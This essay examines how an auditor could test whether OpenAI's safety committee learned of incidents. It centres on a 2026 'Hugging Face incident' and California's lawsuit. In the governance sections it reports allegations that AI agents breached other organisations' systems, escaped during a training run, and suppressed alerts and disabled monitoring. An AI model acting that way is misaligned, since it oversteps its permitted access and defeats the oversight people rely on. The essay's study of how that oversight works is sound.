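The public record of the incident first mentions the SSC on 21 July, about eight weeks after the first sign of the incident. In an announcement that day, OpenAI said its review had "oversight from" the SSC and that it was regularly briefing the committee on new security controls and their impact. A week later, OpenAI promised to go over the completed review with the committee. Its long account of 26 August covers the missed warnings in detail but doesn't mention the committee.

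It is odd that OpenAI used the word "regularly" to describe the briefings one day after staff had identified the cause. The briefings might have begun with the alert on 19 July, or OpenAI might have been describing a plan. The auditor should ask for the slides and the date of the first briefing. OpenAI described briefings about the new controls, which slowed its research, so the auditor should also check the slides to see whether anyone told the committee what happened in May and June.

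Not every alert that didn't reach the committee should count as a failure. A large company's monitoring tools produce many false alarms, part-time directors can't read them all, and the on-call staff in June didn't know what would happen in July. The fair test is whether OpenAI had a rule for telling the committee about serious incidents, whether staff followed it, and whether a sensible rule would have caught this one. If staff followed a rule that kept the committee uninformed until 21 July, the fault was in the rule's design rather than in how staff applied it.

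OpenAI has admitted that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. It has promised clearer rules on who must respond and who can stop or restart a run. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An auditor can use the alert log to check compliance within a few days. The published changes don't require anyone to tell the SSC at any point. A simple rule would be to notify its chair the same day a severe alert leads to a pause.

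### Looking for incidents that never arrived

For incidents, as for releases, the auditor has to build its own list and compare it with the committee's files.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page the company kept updating from July to September, is a good starting point. OpenAI at first understood the incident mainly as a security problem and only later as models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. An auditor who searched for tickets labelled "safety" might have missed the incident entirely, since the July outage could have been assigned to the people who keep servers running. The search should therefore cover security, reliability and legal records, cancelled training runs, and complaints from other companies.

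Staff emails can also help show whether warnings reach the committee. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a New York Times report that two employees had emailed top executives with worries about how OpenAI monitored its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could launch on time. If this is right, the auditor's next step is to find out whether any executive forwarded the warning to the committee.

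In 2024 OpenAI promised the committee regular contact with representatives of the safety and security teams, which would give it another source of information. The auditor can check calendars to see who attended those meetings in spring 2026 and whether the representatives' managers were there, since an engineer may be less frank about a rushed test in front of the person who rushed it.

Auditors can roughly estimate how many incidents they have missed by running two separate searches. Suppose one auditor goes through tickets and alerts and finds 20 serious incidents. Another interviews staff and finds 15, of which 10 are on the first auditor's list. The second auditor therefore found half of the first auditor's 20 incidents. If the interviews also uncovered half of all incidents, there were about 30. The two searches together found 25, so they missed about five. Biologists estimate the number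 of fish in a lake in much the same way. The true number of incidents is probably higher, because both searches could miss an incident that somebody wanted to hide.

### The six-day investigation

METR and Redwood Research investigated what the models did in the incident and why. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people spent six days working on OpenAI's premises. The scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs, so the report can't establish what the SSC knew.

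The evidence was also limited. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May, and nearly all the transcripts the team reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The team had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood member, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

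US senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman on 9 September about press reports that OpenAI had dictated the terms and provided data for only a single week. The one-week figure is nearly right for the transcripts, though the agreed period was longer. OpenAI had originally planned for two days on site but invited the team back twice, the second time with a fuller set of transcripts after the team had pointed out gaps. METR thought OpenAI had been very forthcoming. METR was also unusually frank about its own position. It took no payment beyond about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders had influenced some of its judgement calls in drafting, though it stood by its conclusions.

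A governance auditor could use the report to establish what happened from 7 to 13 July, then ask who knew about it at each stage. Blumenthal asked OpenAI similar questions, including when the SSC learned of the breaches and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. The auditor should ask about requirements too, because the committee now has the power to impose them.

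### Who is on the committee, and who helps them

The SSC had four members in November 2025, and Christiano's arrival makes five if nobody has left. He and Kolter are the only foundation directors without a seat on the company's board, so the other three members would all be company directors and could outvote them. An auditor should therefore look at how each member voted as well as at the result.

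Some foundation directors have business interests tied to OpenAI's. OpenAI named Adam D'Angelo to the safety committee in 2024. He runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer, according to Not For Private Gain. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page critical of the company, reports that he also owns part of the chip company Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. These interests don't show that he has judged a model badly, but if he is still a member, the auditor should check whether he declared both and whether he took part in decisions that affected them.

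The members' limited time may be a bigger problem than their interests. Suppose each of five members gives the committee eight hours a month. If they review 20 releases a year, each member has less than five hours per release, and that leaves no time for incidents. The SSC's actual figures aren't public, but calendars and the board's document system should contain them. Many such systems also record who opened a file and when, so an auditor can check whether each member opened the test results before voting.

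Staff could make up for some of this, but the foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and those it has announced work mainly on grants and general operations. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the foundation a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, so his testimony is weak evidence that the foundation has given up its oversight. The auditor should still find out whether the committee writes its own questions or the company's employees draft them.

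### The board of 2023

OpenAI's earlier board had the power to dismiss the chief executive, and used it to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss him, said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, making it practically impossible for directors to know how well those processes worked.

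According to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), Altman told the board that an internal safety panel had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found an approval for only one. The test programme includes this check for every release, whereas here it happened only because a director was suspicious enough to ask.

OpenAI answered Toner by pointing to a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm concluded that Altman's dismissal followed a breakdown in trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. It also concluded that his conduct did not require his removal. Taylor repeated the point about safety in his reply to Toner.

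This doesn't really answer Toner's complaint that the board had received false information about safety processes, because WilmerHale's conclusion, as summarised, concerns why the board dismissed Altman. Both could be correct if inaccurate safety reports were one of many reasons the directors stopped trusting him. To settle it, somebody would have to compare what Altman told the board with the safety records of the time. WilmerHale may have done so, but readers of the summary can't tell. An auditor should give the summary about as much weight as a statement by OpenAI about its own investigation.

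The 2023 dispute is also a reason to test whether a committee gets reliable information, separately from testing its legal powers. The board had the authority it needed to replace Altman but, on Toner's account, lacked reliable facts. The stronger rights that the restructuring agreements give the SSC don't by themselves remove that weakness, though its right of access to the company's employees might if the committee uses it.

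### Minutes, lawyers and secrets

Even if a foundation gives an auditor access, its lawyers may redact much of the minutes. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between an organisation and its lawyers for the purpose of legal advice. Courts have often held that showing such a document to an outside auditor waives that protection, so an opponent in a lawsuit could then demand it. A foundation that wants to help the auditor could therefore still have good reason to withhold its lawyers' advice. OpenAI faces this risk. Axios reported that by late August, Alabama had sent it a subpoena over the Hugging Face incident, and other state attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents.

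In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court explained that privilege protects communications with lawyers, not the underlying facts. A lawyer's memo on whether the foundation might be liable for a release is privileged, but the date on which the committee received the test results is not, even if the committee told a lawyer about it. Papers that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit have a separate protection, which may survive disclosure. In *United States v. Deloitte* (2010), a federal appeals court held that a company had not lost this protection by showing such papers to its independent auditor.

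The easiest remedy is for the committee to keep legal advice in a separate annex from the start, so that the rest of the minutes can go to the auditor. The foundation's lawyers should give the auditor a list of anything withheld, with the date, the people present and the general subject. If the withheld part is the only evidence of how the committee reached a decision, the auditor should count that decision as a failed test, as it would under ISAE 3402.

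The auditor should ask that lawyers who do not also advise the company make the decisions about access. Otherwise, the people who protect the company from lawsuits would also decide what the auditor may learn about the committee that oversees it. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the foundation's board has its own counsel.

Trade secrets and dangerous technical details are simpler to handle. The auditor can read them in a secure room, take no copies and publish only what readers need, for example that the committee received the results of a test for biological weapons risks two days before it voted. Committee members may also worry that their frank remarks will leak. The auditor can agree not to name speakers, provided it may still report, for example, that two members objected and the minutes left this out.

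Auditors need to check the committee's minutes because secretaries often keep them short, and members approve them afterwards, when they know how things turned out. Drafts, the messages members sent each other before the vote and the questions they put to the company are usually better evidence of the members' reasoning.

### Does watching a committee change it?

An auditor could also sit in on meetings. The PCAOB's standard on evidence warns that an observation is evidence only about the time it was made, and that people may behave differently when watched.

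The US Federal Reserve provided an unusually good test of how publishing a committee's debates changes them. For years, most members of its interest-rate committee apparently didn't know that staff were keeping full transcripts of their meetings. They found out in 1993, and the Fed then began publishing the transcripts five years after each meeting. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage, in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat, in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), found mixed effects. Less experienced members seemed to prepare more thoroughly but also to conform more, and the benefit of the preparation appeared to outweigh the harm from conformity.

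With an auditor in the room, members of a safety committee would probably read the file more carefully and ask more questions, which is good for safety but makes the meeting unrepresentative of the others. A member who thinks the chair is too cautious or too lax might wait to say so in a private phone call. The auditor should therefore base its conclusions mainly on records from before anyone knew about the audit. It could also attend every meeting for a year so that members get used to it, then compare the number of questions and dissenting votes with the year before. It should leave while lawyers give advice, to protect legal privilege.

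The same effect may occur one level down, on the company's board. Kolter and Christiano, both members of the SSC, can observe that board, and the other directors know they are listening. An auditor should look for calls or informal meetings among those directors shortly before official meetings, particularly in weeks when a launch was in doubt.

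## Checking the outside body through regulators, courts and public records

If the foundation refuses the auditor access, the auditor can still read what the foundation and the company have had to disclose to others. State attorneys general and opposing parties in lawsuits can demand documents, and securities and tax law require filings that anyone can read. However, the auditor doesn't choose what information is requested or reported, and hardly any of these records are made to check a safety committee.

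### What the attorneys general receive

A charity has no owners who can complain when its directors neglect their duties, so in the United States the state attorneys general act for its beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies the OpenAI Foundation's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI entitles the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, to several things that the company's auditor would have to ask for:

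- a copy of the contract behind the Safety and Security Committee's (SSC's) approval right, and of any material amendment to it
- advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority
- meetings twice a year with members of the foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee, besides the quarterly ones with company executives
- 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to certain transactions, such as a change of control

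Bonta's office should therefore have the contract that the public can't see. An auditor could ask the office for a copy, or request one under California's Public Records Act. The Act exempts the office's investigation files, so the office will probably refuse while the state is investigating OpenAI.

These rights are weaker when it comes to how the SSC works. The memorandum doesn't require anyone from the SSC to attend the meetings. The Attorney General may hire experts at the foundation's expense, but only to review transactions that need 21 days' notice. Bonta could charge the foundation for an expert to review a merger, but not for one to read the SSC's papers on the Hugging Face incident. A change to the SSC's authority doesn't trigger the clause unless it is part of one of those transactions.

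California also did not verify what OpenAI told it. The Attorney General was "expressly and solely relying" on OpenAI's information, and a deputy general counsel at OpenAI OpCo, the operating company, signed on the foundation's behalf. Delaware hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, but they analysed the restructuring before the SSC had done any work under the new agreements. If the company's auditor cited the states' lack of objection as evidence that the SSC is effective, it would be relying largely on OpenAI's own account.

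Anthropic has no comparable public agreement. According to the lawyers who designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), the company and certain long-standing stockholders can enforce the trust's terms. Bonta said in September 2026 that his office was examining both Anthropic and OpenAI over safety, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. That gives the state a reason to investigate the company, but it doesn't give the state regular information about the trustees.

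### California's suit against the foundation and the company

When Bonta accepted the restructuring, he promised to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). He opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI around the end of that month. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and does not mention the memorandum.

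On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit leaves room for 100 more defendants whom the state may identify later, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about how safely it developed and tested models, and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also alleges that the unsafe testing was a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community. Bonta wants court-ordered changes, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation.

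The complaint contains several details that would interest an auditor:

- OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents by the time of the suit, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.
- On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent allegedly escaped during a training run. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before people intervened.
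- In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, as Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) recounts.

No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, reports that OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face incident.

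The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI has cooperated. The complaint describes OpenAI's response to the subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed Bonta's office several times. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can give several briefings and still hand over few documents. An auditor without subpoena powers should expect at least as much difficulty.

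Neither claim is for breach of the memorandum, and press accounts of the complaint don't mention the memorandum. Bonta could have added a breach claim in the same San Francisco court, because disputes under the memorandum go there. But the memorandum sets no penalties, which may be one reason he preferred the Unfair Competition Law. He may also lack evidence of a breach, or be keeping the argument for later. So the absence of a claim isn't evidence that OpenAI kept its commitments. A complaint can also cite an agreement as background without alleging a breach of it, so an auditor should search the full text for both the memorandum and the SSC.

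The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June over the safety of OpenAI's product, names the foundation as a defendant alongside four other OpenAI entities and Sam Altman. This doesn't show that the foundation did anything wrong, because lawyers often sue every organisation in a group and sort out later who was responsible.

The lawsuit makes the foundation's files easier to reach, because parties generally have to produce relevant documents in discovery. The SSC's minutes from July are an obvious document for the state to request. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery could generate "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". Myrow warned that this depends on the case not settling before trial. Even if it doesn't settle, a court may let the parties keep much of the material confidential.

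An auditor can ask the foundation before the trial for any documents it has already given the state. The foundation would find it hard to argue that copying them again is a burden, or that they are too sensitive for an auditor when its opponent in court has read them.

If the counts of 27 and more than 80 incidents use the same definition, an auditor who relied on OpenAI's public reports would have missed at least 53 incidents. OpenAI may have had a defensible threshold for publication. The auditor should ask for that threshold and the longer list, then check how many of the incidents appear in the company's briefings to the SSC.

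### Twenty commitments, checked one by one

The closest thing to a public audit of the foundation is the September 2026 review by Not For Private Gain. Its method is simple enough for an auditor to copy. The reviewers listed the commitments in the restructuring agreements, cited the paragraph for each, looked for public evidence and gave a rating. The table shows the number of commitments given each rating.

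| Rating | Number | Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | California headquarters; foundation's control of the company; same mission; publication of OpenAI's charter; SSC's power to halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Foundation directors' duties; charitable assets; foundation's consent to major changes; SSC's contractual approval right; SSC chair's access to board meetings; meetings with the Attorneys General; 21-day notices; training for directors on both boards |
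| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Only the mission counts in safety decisions; resources for the foundation; independent majority on the company's board |
| Compliance uncertain | 1 | Governance policies and board committees |
| To be determined | 2 | Second director who serves only the foundation; annual public report |

Thirteen of the 20 ratings are favourable, but eight of those 13 rest on presumption. If each presumption had a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all eight were right would be 0.9<sup>8</sup>, or about 43%.

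It is much safer to presume that a commitment has been kept when a breach would be visible. If OpenAI moved its headquarters to Texas without giving notice, people would still see that it had moved. If the company and the foundation quietly narrowed the contract behind the SSC's approval right, probably nobody outside would know except the Attorneys General, and they would know only if OpenAI sent them the amendment. The review gives both commitments the same rating. An auditor should rate them separately and write "no evidence either way" for the contract.

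Four of the five "compliant" ratings concern things that are still in place, such as a stockholding or a page on OpenAI's website. The fifth depends on the SSC having used its power to halt releases, and the evidence for that is the testimony of its chair, Zico Kolter.

Some of the reviewers' doubts are less well supported. They cite the Hugging Face incident and others to question whether directors put the mission first in safety decisions. Those incidents are a good reason to ask for the board's papers, but they don't show that directors put profit first, because directors can make a terrible decision without considering profit.

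Resolving the doubt about resources also requires another document. The memorandum obliges the company to supply what the foundation reasonably requires, and the foundation's board decides if they disagree. The company would therefore be in breach over the SSC's lack of staff only if the foundation had asked for staff and the company had refused. If the foundation never asked, the fault would be its own, and the auditor would want to know why it thought part-time directors could manage alone.

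The review found that six of the foundation's ten directors at the time had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. They run businesses that deal with OpenAI or work in its field, or hold stakes in its suppliers, and all six also sit on the company's board. But the memorandum lets the company's board decide who is independent. An auditor could find that OpenAI met its commitment on independence and still report the ties, since readers may not share the board's view of them.

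### What has changed since the review

One of the two items that the review left open has an answer. Paul Christiano's appointment, seven weeks before the deadline, satisfies Delaware's requirement of two directors who don't serve on the company's board. California requires "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Even OpenAI's critics treat this requirement as met, and a newcomer serves its purpose at least as well, though a strict reading could mean that someone already on the board in October 2025 had to give up a seat at the company.

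The other item is the company's first annual public report on its progress towards its mission. OpenAI had published none by early September, and the first year under the new structure ended on 28 October. The memorandum requires a report "at least annually" but sets no date, so the first report's due date is debatable. An auditor can mark the item on the second director "compliant", but should not do the same for the report without obtaining a copy.

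Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to cover eight topics, including how the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) learned of incidents, what staff and money it has, and whether it reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The group was right to ask for specific numbers on resources, because an auditor can check a claim like "three full-time staff" against payroll records but can't verify one as vague as "the committee received appropriate support."

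### Who the reviewers are

Three of the review's five signatories work for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), and two work for Encode AI. Both organisations have had legal disputes with OpenAI. LASST sued OpenAI on 29 September, the same month as the review, to stop the company's technology from entering other people's computers without authorisation. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026).

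Encode criticised the restructuring, and in 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, who later signed the review. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that he called the subpoena intimidation. OpenAI replied that it was looking for conflicts of interest related to Elon Musk's lawsuit.

An auditor couldn't accept these reviewers as independent but could check most of what they cite. The reviewers also gave OpenAI the benefit of the doubt eight times, which is more generous than one might expect from people in litigation with it.

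The *OpenAI Report Card*, published in October 2026, is less careful. Its writers probably belong to EyesOnOpenAI, since they mention a letter they sent to Bonta in May. Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* describes EyesOnOpenAI as a coalition of AI-sceptical groups that has repeatedly asked Bonta to investigate OpenAI. The Economic Security Project published the coalition's request that Bonta evaluate whether the foundation's structure and its adherence to the memorandum provide independent oversight.

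The Report Card grades OpenAI by subject rather than by paragraph. On nonprofit control, it concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements but not their intent, since only two of the foundation's 11 directors don't also sit on the company's board. That is a reasonable opinion about the structure, but it isn't a finding of breach, because the agreements require only two such directors.

Two of the card's claims about safety don't match the underlying records. The card states that the memorandum requires the foundation to staff and resource the SSC properly, but the duty falls on the company and covers only what the foundation reasonably requires. The card also suggests that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but its own longer explanation spreads them over roughly two years. OpenAI disbanded two of them, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, in 2024.

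The two reviews also reach different conclusions about OpenAI's mission because they look at different texts. The Report Card criticizes OpenAI for dropping safety from the mission, while Not For Private Gain rates the commitment to keep the mission unchanged as "compliant". The word "safely" disappeared from the short mission statement in the nonprofit's tax return, but the memorandum protects the wording in the certificate of incorporation. An auditor testing the commitment needs the certificate. The change in the tax return may still justify asking how the foundation's leaders now see their job.

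### Securities filings

Anthropic's prospectus is probably the most reliable public description of its trust, because investors can sue under US securities law if a registration statement misstated or left out an important fact. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, but its directors have a defence if they investigated with reasonable care.

Securities law gives readers of a prospectus more protection against false statements of fact than against mistaken opinions. "The trust elected three of our directors" is a statement of fact, while Anthropic's statement that its founders are "distinctly equipped" to look after the mission is an opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong, though it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. An auditor should therefore rely on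 the prospectus more for who holds which votes than for how well they will use them.

The law also protects investors rather than the public. If Anthropic's trustees had never asked to see a safety test and the company didn't disclose this, a court might decide that a reasonable investor wouldn't have cared.

Now that its shares trade publicly, Anthropic must generally report within four business days when a director leaves or when a new one joins between stockholder meetings. If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, Anthropic must also describe the disagreement. Jay Kreps left the board before these rules applied, and his seat then stood empty for months. A similar departure today would give an auditor a dated public record and possibly the director's reason for leaving.

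OpenAI confidentially filed its own papers for a share offering in June 2026, according to *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026). A company must make such a filing public at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. The filing normally includes important contracts as exhibits, so the contract behind the SSC's approval right may become public, perhaps with redactions. If the filing describes the SSC's powers more narrowly than the memorandum does, the auditor should ask both organisations which version they follow.

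### Tax returns and benefit reports

US charities have to give a copy of their tax return, Form 990, to anyone who asks, so the foundation can't withhold it from an auditor. Most of the form deals with money, but a few questions bear on the SSC.

The charity must state whether it made records, at the time, of meetings of its board and of every committee that can act for the board, and explain if it did not. It must also disclose its directors' average weekly hours, certain transactions with insiders, and whether it has conflict-of-interest and whistleblower policies.

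If the return lists two hours a week for a member of the SSC, that is about 100 hours a year for all of the foundation's business, including decisions on a billion dollars of grants. The figure is usually an estimate and doesn't separate SSC work from other work, but an auditor could use it to ask how the member found time to review 20 models. A "yes" on record-keeping is less useful because it shows only that the foundation claims to have minutes. If the auditor is then told that there are none for July, that contradicts the return.

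Timing limits the form's value. With the usual extension, the return for 2025 was not due until mid-November 2026, and it covers only two months under the new structure. The first return to cover a full year, the year of the Hugging Face incident, may not arrive until November 2027. Anthropic's trust is not set up as a charity and probably files nothing comparable.

Delaware requires public benefit corporations to report at least every two years on how they have promoted their stated benefit. The report goes to stockholders, and the law doesn't require the company to publish it or have anyone check it. OpenAI's commitment to publish a report every year is considerably stronger. Both kinds of report come from the company, so an auditor should test any praise they contain for the oversight body.

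### Trial exhibits and whistleblowers

Trial documents have an advantage over almost every other source here because people often wrote them before they expected outsiders to read them. *Musk v. Altman* produced much evidence about OpenAI directors' business interests. The Report Card uses it to list Sam Altman's stakes of more than $2 billion in about nine companies that deal with OpenAI, and calls the pattern "self-dealing". Without adopting that label, an auditor could use the same exhibits to check whether directors declared those interests to the foundation.

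But the lawyers chose the exhibits to win a case about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose, so they had little reason to show the jury a routine model review. If no exhibit shows the SSC rejecting a safety test, that is almost no evidence that it never rejected one.

Unlike the other sources, whistleblowers can describe a warning that someone suppressed. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the Attorney General, among others. From 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised totals of these reports each year. The totals probably won't name the companies involved, so they will be of limited use to an auditor.

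The same law requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to share the reports with their officers and directors at least quarterly. It doesn't mention a foundation's committee, but at OpenAI the memorandum entitles the SSC's chair to any safety information the company shares with its board. The auditor can take each quarterly package from the company's files and check whether Kolter, the chair, also received it. This would be a good test of the SSC's access to bad news, and the auditor can do it without the foundation's help.

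A single whistleblower or outside watchdog may be mistaken, so an auditor can't fairly report an accusation from either as fact. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, February 2026) covers one such accusation, about a model release. The auditor's next step is to look for a dated record that would exist if the accusation were true.

### Safety indices

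The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that in 2023 called for a pause in advanced AI development, publishes an AI Safety Index that grades developers. For the summer 2025 edition, an expert panel graded seven companies on 33 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI received a C. One of the governance indicators covers a company's structure and mandate, so a foundation or trust can affect the grade.

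The panel had no right to read either body's minutes. An auditor who cites Anthropic's prospectus, website and index grade as three pieces of evidence about the LTBT may be counting the same company statements three times. An index is more useful for finding documents the auditor has missed. Where a company answered the questionnaire, the auditor can also compare its answers with what managers said in interviews.

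### A power on paper and a power in use

Nearly all these sources are better at showing that a power exists than that anyone has used it. For example, the memorandum is good evidence that the SSC can halt a release, but it doesn't show whether the SSC has read any test results.

| Record | Does the power exist? | Did anyone use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Restructuring agreements | Strong evidence | None |
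| Certificate of incorporation | Strong evidence for powers over directors | None |
| Prospectus and later securities filings | Strong evidence, backed by liability | Good for directors' elections and departures; little on safety decisions |
| Form 990 | Little | Directors' hours and whether minutes exist |
| Annual mission or benefit report | The company's description | The company's description |
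| Testimony and trial exhibits | Sometimes | Good for the events the lawyers asked about |
| Whistleblower reports | Little | Potentially strong, once a record confirms them |
| Safety indices | Second-hand | Second-hand |

Suppose OpenAI's managers give their auditor a signed letter stating that the company promptly informed the SSC of every serious incident in 2026. The auditor could check the letter against public material. OpenAI's announcement of 21 July mentions briefings to the SSC, which corroborates a small part of the letter, though the announcement comes from the same company. The 80 incidents in California's complaint give the auditor reason to ask for more evidence, starting with the full list and the date the SSC heard of each one.

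The alleged escape on 20 September might be a reason to doubt the letter. The run reportedly continued for two hours, but OpenAI's promised rule gives staff only 30 minutes to rule out a severe alert. The auditor should find out whether the rule was in force that day, how staff classified the alert and when the SSC learned of it. If the company can't produce a briefing, the auditor shouldn't accept the word "every" in the letter, even though the allegation is unproven.

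If the foundation stays silent throughout the audit, the auditor can still write an accurate finding, such as "The committee has the power to halt a release, and its chair has testified that it twice requested delays. We could not establish when it learned of 14 of the 20 incidents we examined." These numbers are invented, but an auditor could get real ones from the company's files and the public record.
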